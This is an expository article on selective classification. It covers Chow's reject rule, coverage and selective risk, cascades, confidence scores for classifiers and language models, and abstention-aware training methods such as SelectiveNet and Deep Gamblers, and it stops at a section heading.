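# Models that abstain when unsure, and cascades built from them

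## What it means for a model to abstain, and what a cascade is

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "grant" or "refuse" for a loan application. An ordinary classifier always gives an answer, even when its best guess is little better than chance. An abstaining model can also return "I don't know". A cascade runs several abstaining models in a fixed order and passes an input to the next model only if the previous one abstains. Some inputs will get no answer from any of the models, so the designer has to choose a default action for them in advance, called the fallback, such as handing the case to a person or bringing a machine to a safe stop.

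The idea is older than most of machine learning. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, studied machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on business documents such as cheques. Worn printing and electrical noise distorted the characters, and an undetected misreading usually did more harm than a refusal to read, so Chow's design had one channel for each character and one more for rejection. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), written at IBM, Chow returned to the problem and had rejected characters rescanned or inspected manually, which were early forms of a cascade's second stage and fallback. Agrawala reprinted both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). For decades afterwards, researchers mostly added reject options to one learning method at a time. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations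 of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave the subject its current name and a general framework. Language models have since drawn many more people to it. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, surveyed dozens of ways to make these models decline a question. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, presents passing an input to another model as a remedy both for language models inventing facts and for their being expensive to run.

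### Coverage, selective risk and joint error

El-Yaniv and Wiener define a selective classifier as a pair (f, g), where f is an ordinary classifier and g is a selection function that gives, for each input x, the probability that the pair returns f(x) instead of abstaining. The definition allows this choice to be random, but in practice g is nearly always 0 or 1 and is set by comparing a confidence score with a threshold. The score is computed for each input and is meant to be higher when the prediction is more likely to be right. A common choice is the largest of the classifier's output probabilities. The model answers if the score is at or above the threshold and abstains otherwise.

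Three quantities describe how such a pair behaves. Coverage, E[g(X)], is the share of inputs that receive a prediction. Selective risk is the error rate on those inputs. Joint error is the share of all inputs that receive a wrong prediction, and it equals coverage times selective risk. For example, a model that answers half its inputs and gets 4% of those answers wrong has a joint error of 2%.

The two error rates are easy to confuse. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) calls the joint error "generalized risk" and matches each rate to a different use. A patient whose scan has already passed the threshold needs the selective risk, because it is the chance that this accepted prediction is wrong. Someone assessing the whole system before it has processed any scans needs the joint error. Neither rate is very informative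 without the coverage, since a model that abstains on everything has a joint error of zero.

The two rates also respond differently to a stricter threshold. Raising the threshold only removes answers, so the joint error can never go up, but the selective risk can rise if the removed answers were more accurate than the ones that remain. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, shows that the selective risk never rises if and only if, for any two scores a < b, the predictions that score between a and b are no more accurate, on average, than those that score above b. This is because accuracy above the lower threshold is a weighted mean of accuracy above the higher threshold and accuracy in the band between them, so removing the band avoids lowering accuracy exactly when the band is no more accurate than the rest. Doku concedes that the condition amounts to requiring that confidence track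 accuracy, but a developer can check it on labelled data before relying on the threshold.

Moving the threshold from strict to lax traces out the risk-coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage. At one end is ordinary classification, where the model answers everything. At the other is what El-Yaniv and Wiener call perfect learning, where a selective classifier is certain never to err, and they ask how much coverage it can keep. Their construction assumes that the labels contain no noise and that the true rule belongs to a known class of candidate rules. The classifier keeps every candidate that fits all the training examples and answers only where all of them agree. Since the true rule is among them, an agreed answer has to be right. With finitely many candidates, the uncovered share shrinks in proportion to one over the number of training examples. With infinitely many,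 the coverage guarantee can fail. For classifiers that separate two categories by a straight line or plane, El-Yaniv and Wiener give a distribution of inputs on which any learner with zero risk must reject everything. They do recover useful coverage for some other distributions, such as mixtures of bell curves. Because real labels are seldom free of noise, the result is better read as a description of the extreme end of the curve than as a practical method.

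A classifier of known accuracy also has a simple ideal curve of accuracy against coverage. Suppose a model is right on 90% of inputs and its score ranks every right answer above every wrong one. It can answer up to 90% of inputs without a mistake. Beyond that point every further answer is wrong, so its accuracy at coverage c is 0.9/c, or 94.7% at 95% coverage. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures how far real models fall short of this ideal and bounds the shortfall by a sum of five terms: noise in the labels, a model too limited to learn the best rule, a score that misorders inputs, chance variation in a finite sample, and a remainder that includes imperfect training and changes in the data after training.

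### Chow's rule

Where on the curve should a model sit? Chow's answer starts from costs. Let a right answer cost nothing, a wrong answer 1, and an abstention d, a number between 0 and 1. For a given input, let p be the probability that the model's best answer is right. Answering then has an expected cost of 1 − p, and abstaining costs d for certain. Answering is at least as cheap when 1 − p ≤ d, that is, when

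p ≥ 1 − d.

This is Chow's rule. It picks the action with the lower expected cost for each input, so no other rule can have a lower average cost. When costs are in money, d is the extra cost of an abstention over a right answer, divided by the extra cost of an error over a right answer. If a misread cheque costs $50 to correct and having a clerk read it costs $1, then d is 0.02, and the machine should answer only when it has at least a 98% chance of being right. The 1957 paper also proves that, among all rules that reject the same share of inputs, a threshold on the highest probability leaves the fewest errors, so the rule is also optimal for an operator who does not want to name costs.

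With n categories, the best answer always has a probability of at least 1/n, so the model never abstains once d exceeds 1 − 1/n. With two categories, that happens when the penalty for abstaining is more than half the penalty for an error. Each answer is wrong with probability at most d, so the selective risk is also at most d, and the joint error is at most d times the coverage. Answers to inputs right at the threshold are wrong with probability d. At d = 0.01, removing one more error therefore takes about a hundred more abstentions, ninety-nine of them on inputs the model would have answered correctly.

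In an example from the 1970 paper, a model has to abstain on three eighths of its inputs to avoid getting one eighth of them wrong. The inputs come from two equally common categories and are classified by a single measurement. Its values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for the first category, and between 0.5 and 2.5 for the second. Only the overlap from 0.5 to 1 is in doubt. Three eighths of all inputs fall there, and each of them belongs to the first category with probability two thirds. If d is below one third, the model should abstain on the whole overlap, and it then makes no errors. If d is above one third, it should answer everything, and it gets one eighth of the inputs wrong.

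Chow's optimality proof takes p to be the true probability, which no trained model has. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong. They proposed a separate threshold for each category and reported an advantage for it on remote-sensing images. In practice d is also hard to set, since few hospitals could put a number on the harm of a wrong diagnosis. Franc, Průša and Voráček (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compared Chow's cost model with an alternative that needs no costs, which is to fix the highest acceptable selective risk and maximise coverage under it. One can also fix the coverage and minimise the risk. According to Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*,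 the optimal strategies under these formulations are similar, so the choice depends largely on which number the operator can state. Whether a limit that holds on a finite sample also holds on new inputs is a separate statistical question.

### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score can be good in two ways. It is calibrated if it matches how often the predictions are right, so that about 80% of predictions with a score of 0.8 are right. It ranks well if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones, even if the scores don't match those frequencies.

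Good calibration and good ranking do not imply each other. A model that is right on 90% of inputs and gives every one of them a score of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for abstaining because any threshold keeps either everything or nothing. Halving all the scores of a model that ranks well destroys its calibration but preserves their order, so the risk-coverage curve stays the same and only the threshold has to change.

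The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ordering has 1. Galil and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance Of 523 Imagenet Classifiers*, point out that psychologists have for decades used an equivalent quantity, equal to twice the AUROC minus one, to measure how well people's confidence tracks their own correctness.

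The AUROC also has a limitation, because it doesn't measure the accuracy of the underlying classifier. A model that is right 60% of the time and one that is right 99% of the time can have the same AUROC but very different selective risks. Traub and colleagues therefore prefer the area under the curve of joint error against coverage, which responds to both accuracy and ranking. They argue that the more common area under the selective-risk curve gives too much weight to a few errors made at high confidence. In their tests of 13 confidence scores, the new measure substantially changed how the scores ranked on five of six datasets.

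Recalibrating a model after training usually doesn't make it abstain better, though developers often expect it to. Any adjustment that maps higher scores to higher scores keeps the inputs in the same order, and Rabanser and Papernot find that such methods do little to close the gap to the ideal curve. A score that reorders the inputs does help, for example one that draws on richer features of the input or on several models at once. One group had earlier reported that calibration harmed abstention, while Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling, a standard method, could improve it. Rabanser and Papernot reconcile these findings by examining how each method changes the ranking. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) gives a clear example of harm, in which the best calibration method overall lowered the AUROC in most cases. That method sorts scores into about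 ten bins and gives every input in a bin the same value, so a threshold can no longer separate inputs within a bin.

Whether calibration or ranking matters depends on how the operator sets the threshold. An operator who applies Chow's rule directly, so that the model answers whenever its score is at least 1 − d, needs calibration, at least near that value. An operator who picks the threshold by counting errors on a calibration set (labelled examples kept out of training) needs only good ranking. For most abstaining models, then, good ranking is rarer and more valuable than calibration, which is comparatively easy to repair afterwards.

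### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar inputs

A model can abstain for two reasons. The first is that the input is ambiguous, such as a handwritten stroke that could be a 1 or a 7, or any measurement in the overlap of Chow's example. More training data would not resolve the ambiguity. The second is that the input is clear but unlike anything in the training data. Ruggieri and Pugnana call the first case ambiguity rejection and the second novelty rejection. Their example of novelty rejection is a medical model that withholds predictions for patients younger than any it was trained on.

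A single score may not catch both ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs. Ambiguous inputs lie close to the boundary between categories, where the highest output probability is low. An unfamiliar input may lie far from both the training data and the boundary, and the model can then return a wrong answer with a high score. Novelty rejection needs a different signal, such as an estimate of how common similar inputs were in training.

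Doku's experiments, mostly on recommender systems, give some idea of what goes wrong when the confidence signal does not match the source of error. When errors came from missing data, as with a new user who had rated few films, abstaining on low confidence raised accuracy almost steadily. When errors came from changing tastes, a score that counted past ratings did no better than abstaining at random, because the ratings, though plentiful, reflected tastes that users no longer had. Accuracy fell at three points where a stricter threshold should have raised it. Signals based on disagreement among several models and on features that tracked recent behaviour reduced the number of these drops to one or two.

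Language models have additional reasons to abstain. Wen and colleagues distinguish questions that nobody could answer as posed, because they are vague or ask for something unknowable, from questions that this particular model is likely to get wrong. Their third reason is human values, which covers refusals to help with something harmful. These refusals don't depend on the model's chance of being right, so the arithmetic above doesn't apply to them.

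The distinction between ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs matters for cascades because a second model can help with only some of the inputs the first one passes on. An input that is unfamiliar to the first model may well be familiar to the second. But if the input itself is ambiguous, a second model that receives the same information cannot resolve the ambiguity, and ideally it would abstain too.

### A cascade in numbers

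Each stage of a cascade consists of a model and its threshold, and a deferral rule determines whether the stage answers or passes the input on. The simplest rule passes on every input that scores below the threshold. Cascades are usually built to save resources. Ruggieri and Pugnana describe a predictor that uses few features and little energy and is accurate enough for most cases, followed by a more resource-intensive predictor for the difficult ones. In Mao's terms, abstention is the special case of deferral in which there is a single expert and a constant penalty for deferring to it. For the first stage of a cascade, the d in Chow's rule is then the penalty for everything that happens after it defers.

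Suppose 1,000 inputs arrive at a cascade of two models, and that the second costs ten times as much to run as the first.

| | Inputs received | Answered | Errors | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model | 1,000 | 800 | 30 | 80% | 3.75% |
| Second model | 200 | 120 | 12 | 60% | 10% |
| Whole cascade | 1,000 | 920 | 42 | 92% | 4.6% |

The remaining 80 inputs go to the fallback. If one run of the first model takes 1 unit of compute, the first stage uses 1,000 units and the second uses 2,000, an average of 3 units per input. Sending every input straight to the second model would use 10 units per input.

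Adding the second model raises coverage from 80% to 92%, but it also raises selective risk from 3.75% to 4.6% and joint error from 3% to 4.2%. If the first threshold stays the same, a second stage can only add answers, so it can never reduce joint error. The cascade's selective risk is the average of the two stages' risks, weighted by how many inputs each one answers. To lower that average, the second model would have had to make no more than four errors in its 120 answers. Its error rate was 10%, but it received only the inputs that were hard for the first model, and it might do far better than the first model on the full 1,000.

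The second stage turned 120 abstentions into answers, 12 of them wrong. Ignoring computation, that is worthwhile only if d is above 0.1, meaning that an abstention is more than a tenth as bad as an error. With d at 0.02, the operator of the cheque reader would do better to send all 200 to the clerk. The operator should also raise the first model's threshold, because the model's selective risk of 3.75% is above the 2% ceiling that Chow's rule implies.

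## How a model's confidence is measured

An abstaining model needs a confidence score to compare with a threshold. Some scores use numbers that the model already produces. Others need extra runs, labelled examples or access to the model's internals.

### Scores from a classifier's output

A neural-network classifier computes an unbounded number, called a logit, for each class. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. Three common confidence scores use only these outputs, so they require almost no extra computation. The highest class probability is the probability of the predicted class. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how widely the probability is spread over the classes, and a low value means high confidence. The logit gap is the largest logit minus the second largest.

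With two categories, these scores always put inputs in the same order. With three or more they can disagree, as they do for a pair of inputs that Rabanser and Papernot use as an example:

| | Logits | Highest probability | Entropy | Logit gap | Highest probability, logits divided by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 0.411 |
| Input B | 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.79 | 0.1 | 0.428 |

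For input A, e⁻² is 0.1353 and e⁻³ is 0.0498, so the highest probability is 0.1353 / (0.1353 + 0.0498 + 0.0498) = 0.576. The model is more confident on A by highest probability and logit gap, but more confident on B by entropy, because B's third category has almost no probability. If the probabilities are accurate, A is the better input to answer, since its top answer has a 57.6% chance of being right and B's has 51.2%. Entropy measures uncertainty across all the categories, which is not quite the same as the chance that the top answer is wrong.

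Streeter (2018), in *Approximation Algorithms for Cascading Prediction Models*, compared the three scores on Inception-v3, a Google image classifier, using ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. Streeter also fitted a logistic regression on 25,000 images to predict from all three scores whether the classifier was right, and tested it on another 25,000. Inception-v3 was right on 77% of images overall, but its accuracy exceeded 95% on the 44% of images with the largest logit gap. The learned model gave an almost identical trade-off between accuracy and the share of images answered, probably because all its inputs came from the same set of output probabilities.

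Even with this good result, the figures imply that Inception-v3 would have been right on about 63% of the images it refused. A confidence score that ranked every right answer above every wrong one could have let the model answer 81% of the images at 95% accuracy.

### Why rescaling changes so little

Temperature scaling, the standard way to correct a classifier's calibration, divides every logit by the same positive number T, which the developer picks using held-out data. Many networks are overconfident, and a T above 1 flattens their probabilities so they match the networks' accuracy more closely. Temperature scaling doesn't change the predicted category.

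The order of the inputs mostly stays the same too. With two categories, the highest probability equals 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/T)), which rises with the logit gap at any T, so the order can't change. The order by logit gap stays the same for any number of categories, because every gap shrinks by the same factor. With three or more categories, the order by highest probability can change. The last column of the table shows B ahead of A at T = 3, and the two change places at about T = 1.7.

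Temperature scaling can swap the order of two inputs ranked by confidence, but Rabanser and Papernot argue that this is rare because it requires finely matched logits. Their experiments are better evidence than this argument, since two inputs that have swapped stay swapped at every higher temperature. They tested three networks of different sizes on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Temperature scaling improved calibration for all three but left their distance from the perfect risk-coverage curve largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced that distance the most.

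### Ensembles and distance from the training data

Such a group of networks is called an ensemble. Its members start from different random settings, so they tend to agree on clear, familiar inputs and disagree on others. A developer can use their averaged probability as the confidence score or measure their disagreement directly. An ensemble of five takes about five times as much computation to train and run as a single network, and it doesn't reveal errors that all five members share.

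Distance scores need only one network. They compare its internal representation of an input, usually a list of numbers from one of the last layers, with its representations of the training examples. The nearest-neighbour score uses the distance to the k-th closest example. The Mahalanobis score uses the distance to the closest category average, adjusted for how much the training data vary in each direction. Both can flag unfamiliar inputs, but they can miss an ambiguous input that lies close to many training examples.

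Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, describe what all these scores are trying to approximate. Let p_c(x) be the density of inputs like x among those the classifier gets right, and p_w(x) the density among those it gets wrong. The ideal score is the likelihood ratio

s(x) = p_c(x) / p_w(x).

The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that a threshold on this ratio accepts the fewest wrong answers of any rule that rejects the same share of right ones. The ratio rises with the probability that the classifier is right on x, so it orders inputs exactly as Chow's p does. The new formulation also makes it possible to see when each practical score gives this ideal order. The highest probability does if it equals the true chance of being right on every input. The logit gap also requires that all categories below the top two have negligible probability.

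A plain distance score doesn't account for whether the classifier was right on the nearby examples, so Heng and Soh separate the training examples that the classifier got right from those it got wrong. They score a new input by how much closer it is to the right ones than to the wrong ones. They also tried adding this score to the logit gap.

The tests mixed ordinary inputs with altered ones from the same categories, such as sketches or corrupted photographs. They used two image classifiers, CLIP and EVA, and a language classifier for Amazon product reviews. The table gives the area between each score's risk-coverage curve and the perfect curve, scaled so that 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than abstaining at random. The image columns are averages over seven test sets for CLIP and four for EVA.

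| Score | CLIP | EVA | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.387 | 0.264 | 0.401 |
| Logit gap | 0.200 | 0.172 | 0.410 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.474 | 0.282 | 0.711 |
| Distance to right versus wrong examples | 0.225 | 0.188 | 0.412 |
| The same, plus the logit gap | 0.163 | 0.166 | 0.394 |

On CLIP, separating right from wrong examples more than halved the area for nearest-neighbour distance. The logit gap alone still did better and needs no stored examples. Combining the two helped clearly on CLIP but only slightly on EVA and on reviews. With only 0.1% of the labelled ImageNet examples, the combination just matched the logit gap. The logit gap is therefore a sensible default for image classifiers, and the distance term is worth adding when there is plenty of labelled data.

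None of these numbers shows an operator why an input is doubtful. In *CHASE*, Jhawar, Geng and colleagues (2026) studied videos of vesicles, tiny fluid-filled sacs, in which a connection between two sacs may be hidden. They trained one predictor of the next frame for connected pairs and another for separate pairs, and abstained when both predicted about equally well. In simulations at 80% coverage, the selective risk was 3.80%, against 3.82% for an ensemble. But the share of abstentions that were on truly ambiguous videos was four percentage points higher than the ensemble's.

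### Where the remaining gap comes from

Streeter's classifier fell well short of a perfect selector. The five terms in Rabanser and Papernot's bound on such a shortfall work as follows at a given coverage:

- **Noise** is the average chance, over the accepted inputs, that even the best possible rule would be wrong.
- **Model limits** are the accuracy lost on those inputs because the classifier departs from the best rule.
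- **Misordering** is the difference between the accuracy on the accepted inputs and the accuracy on an equally large set that the classifier was most likely to get right.
- **Sampling error** shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of test examples n grows.
- **The remainder** covers imperfect training, changed inputs, a threshold set on too few examples, and ties between scores.

The bound's terms overlap because noise and model limits on the accepted inputs already add up to the selective risk. The bound is therefore better for listing causes than for measuring how much each one contributes.

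Rabanser and Papernot varied the causes one at a time. Increasing the size of Gemma 3, Google's family of open language models, from 4 to 12 billion parameters reduced the area between the actual and perfect curves from 0.107 to 0.082 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. For the smaller model, the area was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the quarter labelled noisiest. They sorted the questions by how much people and language models agreed on them, so some of the "noisy" ones may just have been hard. In separate image tests, the gap widened as the inputs differed more from the training data.

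A better confidence score mainly reduces misordering. Training a small network to predict the classifier's errors from its internal features can show how much there is to gain. If this network predicts errors better than the classifier's confidence does, the features contain information that the score doesn't capture. Rabanser and Papernot found little to gain on CIFAR-10, an easier set with ten categories. On CIFAR-100 and a set of car photographs, they found much more to gain for ordinary networks but little for ensembles. The inputs to Streeter's learned accuracy model did not include such features.

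### Token probabilities and repeated samples

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the answer letter works like a classifier's highest class probability. For free text, the simplest score multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. Longer answers then score lower merely because more probabilities are multiplied, so developers often average the log-probabilities instead. These scores need no extra runs of the model, but they require the token probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide.

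Token probabilities are also assigned to specific wordings, whereas an operator cares about meanings. For example, a model that chooses tokens with some randomness might answer "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times. Six answers say Canberra, in three different wordings used twice each, three say only "Sydney", and one says "Melbourne". The agreement score is the share of answers that match the most common one. If a program compares exact wordings, the most common answer is "Sydney", with a score of 0.3, but if it groups answers by meaning, the most common is Canberra, with 0.6.

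Semantic entropy applies the entropy formula to these groups. In the example it is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90,

compared with 1.56 for the exact wordings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed this score to catch what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that the model produces arbitrarily. To form the groups, a program typically uses another language model to check whether each of two answers implies the other. The whole procedure costs ten answers instead of one, plus the comparisons.

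For short factual answers, a score that takes less compute can work as well as comparing repeated samples. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two sets of 1,000 trivia questions. A score based on the first token of a single answer had a mean AUROC of 0.820, against 0.793 for agreement in meaning among repeated samples. The first token often determines a one-word answer, so the result may not hold for long answers.

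A model can also give the same wrong answer consistently. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models of 2025, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the full GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level in 62% of cases and was wrong in 36% of them. The two models had similar overall accuracy, so the larger model's greater consistency made its agreement score less useful.

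### The model's own judgement and stated confidence

A developer can also show the model its own answer and ask whether it is true, instead of sampling again. The score, often called P(True), is the probability the model gives to the token "True". *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of variants such as capitalised forms, so that the score does not depend on spelling. The check takes only one short extra run, but the same model produces the answer and checks it, so a false belief can affect both the answer and the score.

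A simpler method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, which works even when its probabilities are hidden. The replies tend to be coarse. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 91.4% of the numbers from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61.1% from reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Many answers therefore share the same score, which leaves few distinct places to set a threshold. When the probabilities are visible, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes averaging over all ten possible first digits of the confidence figure, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking the digit the model prints.

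The numbers also depend on the wording of the request, and most benchmarks try only one wording, according to *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026). The task matters too. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that most models tested in June 2026 overstated their accuracy, by up to 29 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, tested in July, was off by only 0.1 points on average. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), where models had to find evidence to answer questions, GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried.

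Even in the portrait test, GPT-5.6-sol's average confidence was only 8.5 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones. The largest difference for any model was 12.4 points. GPT-5.6-sol's confidence was well calibrated on average, but the small difference made it a weak guide to which answers to withhold.

### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text, to predict whether its answer is right. The developer trains the probe on questions with known answers. Once trained, it takes very little compute to run, but it requires access to the activations, which users of most commercial models do not have.

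Probes have done well where stated confidence has failed. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 answered 57.2% of questions correctly but stated the highest possible confidence on 97.7% of them. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, close to chance. Entropy computed from the logits in a single run had an AUROC of 0.701, compared with 0.805 for a probe on the last layer and 0.837 for a probe on a middle layer.

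The main weakness of probes trained on labelled answers is that they learn from particular questions and can lose accuracy on other subjects. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) instead trains probes to predict whether semantic entropy would be high. This training needs repeated samples but no labelled answers, and the trained probe gives an estimate from a single run.

Researchers have not settled on a ranking of confidence scores for language models. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), earlier comparisons of stated confidence with token probabilities disagree, and the way researchers measure the two can change which one looks better, even on identical answers. A developer choosing between them should therefore compare them on questions from the intended application.

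### Confident errors

If all ten answers in the Australian example had been "Sydney", agreement would be 1 and semantic entropy 0, the same as for a unanimous right answer. Any threshold that refused this answer would therefore also refuse every unanimous right answer. With every other score too, a threshold that removes a wrong answer also removes all the answers that score the same or lower, including right ones, so removing a wrong answer with the highest possible score means removing every answer.

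Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common such errors are and how well existing scores catch them. They called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's most likely answer, and that answer was wrong. Across nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on science questions, the scores had these AUROCs:

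| Score | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Among the scores that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting errors that varied, but it fell to about chance on self-consistent ones. The probe lost the least accuracy there. These errors do not always come from missing knowledge. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documents highly certain errors on questions that the same model can answer correctly.

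A different model can help detect self-consistent errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made such an error, the larger Llama 3.1 consistently made the same one in only 9.6% of cases. Tan and colleagues gave the first model's answers to another model and added a probe on that model's activations, which raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors in the table from 0.79 to 0.87. Different models' errors are only partly independent, since Ding found that GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. A simple cascade doesn't get the benefit of a different model on confident errors, because it passes on only low-scoring inputs. These errors never reach the second model, even if it would have answered correctly.

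## Training classifiers with an option to abstain

Developers trained most of the classifiers described so far to answer every input, then added the option to abstain by setting a threshold on the classifiers' scores. This works with any existing model, and developers can change the threshold without retraining. But they have to keep some labelled examples out of training, and *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) warns that splitting the data can add random variation to both the classifier and the rule for abstaining.

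Training on every input may also waste effort on inputs that the model will later refuse. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) compares this to an exam with ten questions, one per topic, where each student answers five. A student who studies only the five easiest topics will probably beat one who has to study all ten. By the same reasoning, a network that will answer 70% of its inputs should concentrate on those. The comparison makes the task look a little easier than it is, because students can see which topic a question belongs to, while a network also has to learn which inputs are easy.

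### A selection head with a coverage target

SelectiveNet is a single network with three outputs, called heads, that share most of their layers. The prediction head gives the category. The selection head gives a number g between 0 and 1, and the network answers if g is high enough. The auxiliary head also predicts the category, but only during training. The developer picks a target coverage c, and the first two heads learn by minimising

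Σ gᵢℓᵢ / Σ gᵢ + 32 · max(0, c − ḡ)²,

where ℓᵢ is the prediction head's loss on training example i and ḡ is the average of g.

The first term is a weighted average of the losses, so the network can reduce it by lowering g on examples it gets wrong. The second term stops it from lowering g everywhere. With a target of 80%, an average g of 0.7 adds a penalty of 32 × 0.1² = 0.32, while an average of 0.8 or more adds nothing. This expression makes up half of the training loss. The other half is the auxiliary head's ordinary classification loss on all examples. Geifman and El-Yaniv say that without this auxiliary loss, the network would settle on the wrong subset of examples before it had learned useful features.

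SelectiveNet still needs a threshold after training. On CIFAR-10, a network trained for 75% coverage answered 80% of the test images, so Geifman and El-Yaniv reset the threshold on g using a separate set of images, which did not need labels. They also trained a new network for each coverage level, although their results suggest that the exact target matters little. At 80% coverage, the network trained for 90% had a selective risk of 0.79%, compared with 0.86% for the one trained for 80%. At 70% coverage, however, the network trained for 90% had a higher risk than the one trained for 70% (0.51% compared with 0.32%).

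### An abstain category priced like a bet

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, did without the separate head and the coverage target. They added one more category, "abstain", to the classifier's output and treated each input as a horse race. The network divides a stake of 1 among the categories and can hold some of it back by assigning it to "abstain". A bet on the true category pays o times its size, a bet on any other category pays nothing, and the part held back keeps its value. If b_y is the share on the true category and b₀ the share held back, the loss is

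−ln(o · b_y + b₀).

With o = 1 and nothing held back, this is cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers.

Suppose o is 2 and a smudged digit has a 70% chance of being a 7, a 20% chance of being a 1, and a 10% chance of being a 9. The table compares three ways to divide the stake.

| Division of the stake | Loss if 7 | Loss if 1 | Loss if 9 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 on 7, 0.2 on 1, 0.1 on 9 | −0.34 | 0.92 | 1.61 | 0.11 |
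| Everything held back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 on 7, 0.6 held back | −0.34 | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.08 |

In the last row, if the digit is a 7, the network ends with 2 × 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.4, and −ln 1.4 is −0.34. No other division has a lower average loss. In general, holding everything back is best unless the most likely category has a probability above 1/o, which is 50% here. The payoff o therefore sets the threshold for abstaining, as the penalty d does in Chow's rule, with 1/o in place of 1 − d.

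After training, a developer can set a threshold on the share held back, so one network works at every coverage level. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) instead gives a fixed rule, under which the model answers if o times the largest category share exceeds the share held back. For the smudged digit, o times the largest share is 0.8 and the share held back is 0.6, so the model answers "7".

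The payoff has to lie between 1 and the number of categories. Below 1, even a winning bet loses money. Above the number of categories, spreading bets evenly guarantees a profit, so the network never holds any money back. Even within this range, a low payoff can ruin training. On CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, networks with payoffs below 6.3 learned to abstain on everything. This makes sense because an untrained network has about a one-in-ten chance of being right, so its early bets lose money on average. Liu and colleagues solved the problem by using cross-entropy for the first 100 passes through the data.

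The two papers used the same type of network on CIFAR-10 and reported these selective risks, in per cent:

| Coverage | Plain network, highest probability | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79 | 6.79 | 6.12 |
| 90% | 2.89 | 2.43 | 2.19 |
| 80% | 1.05 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.43 |

The Deep Gamblers network was more accurate even when it never abstained, so part of its advantage came from better classification rather than better abstaining. Liu and colleagues argued that the loss gives the network a better internal representation of the images, and they did not regard the learned abstention score as the core of their method.

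One possible reason is that hard examples have less influence during training. If a network assigns a probability of 0.1 to the true category and 0.8 to abstaining, with o = 2, the gradient that raises the true category's logit has size 0.1. Under cross-entropy, a network that assigns 0.1 to the true category gets a gradient of size 0.9.

### A predictor and a separate rejector

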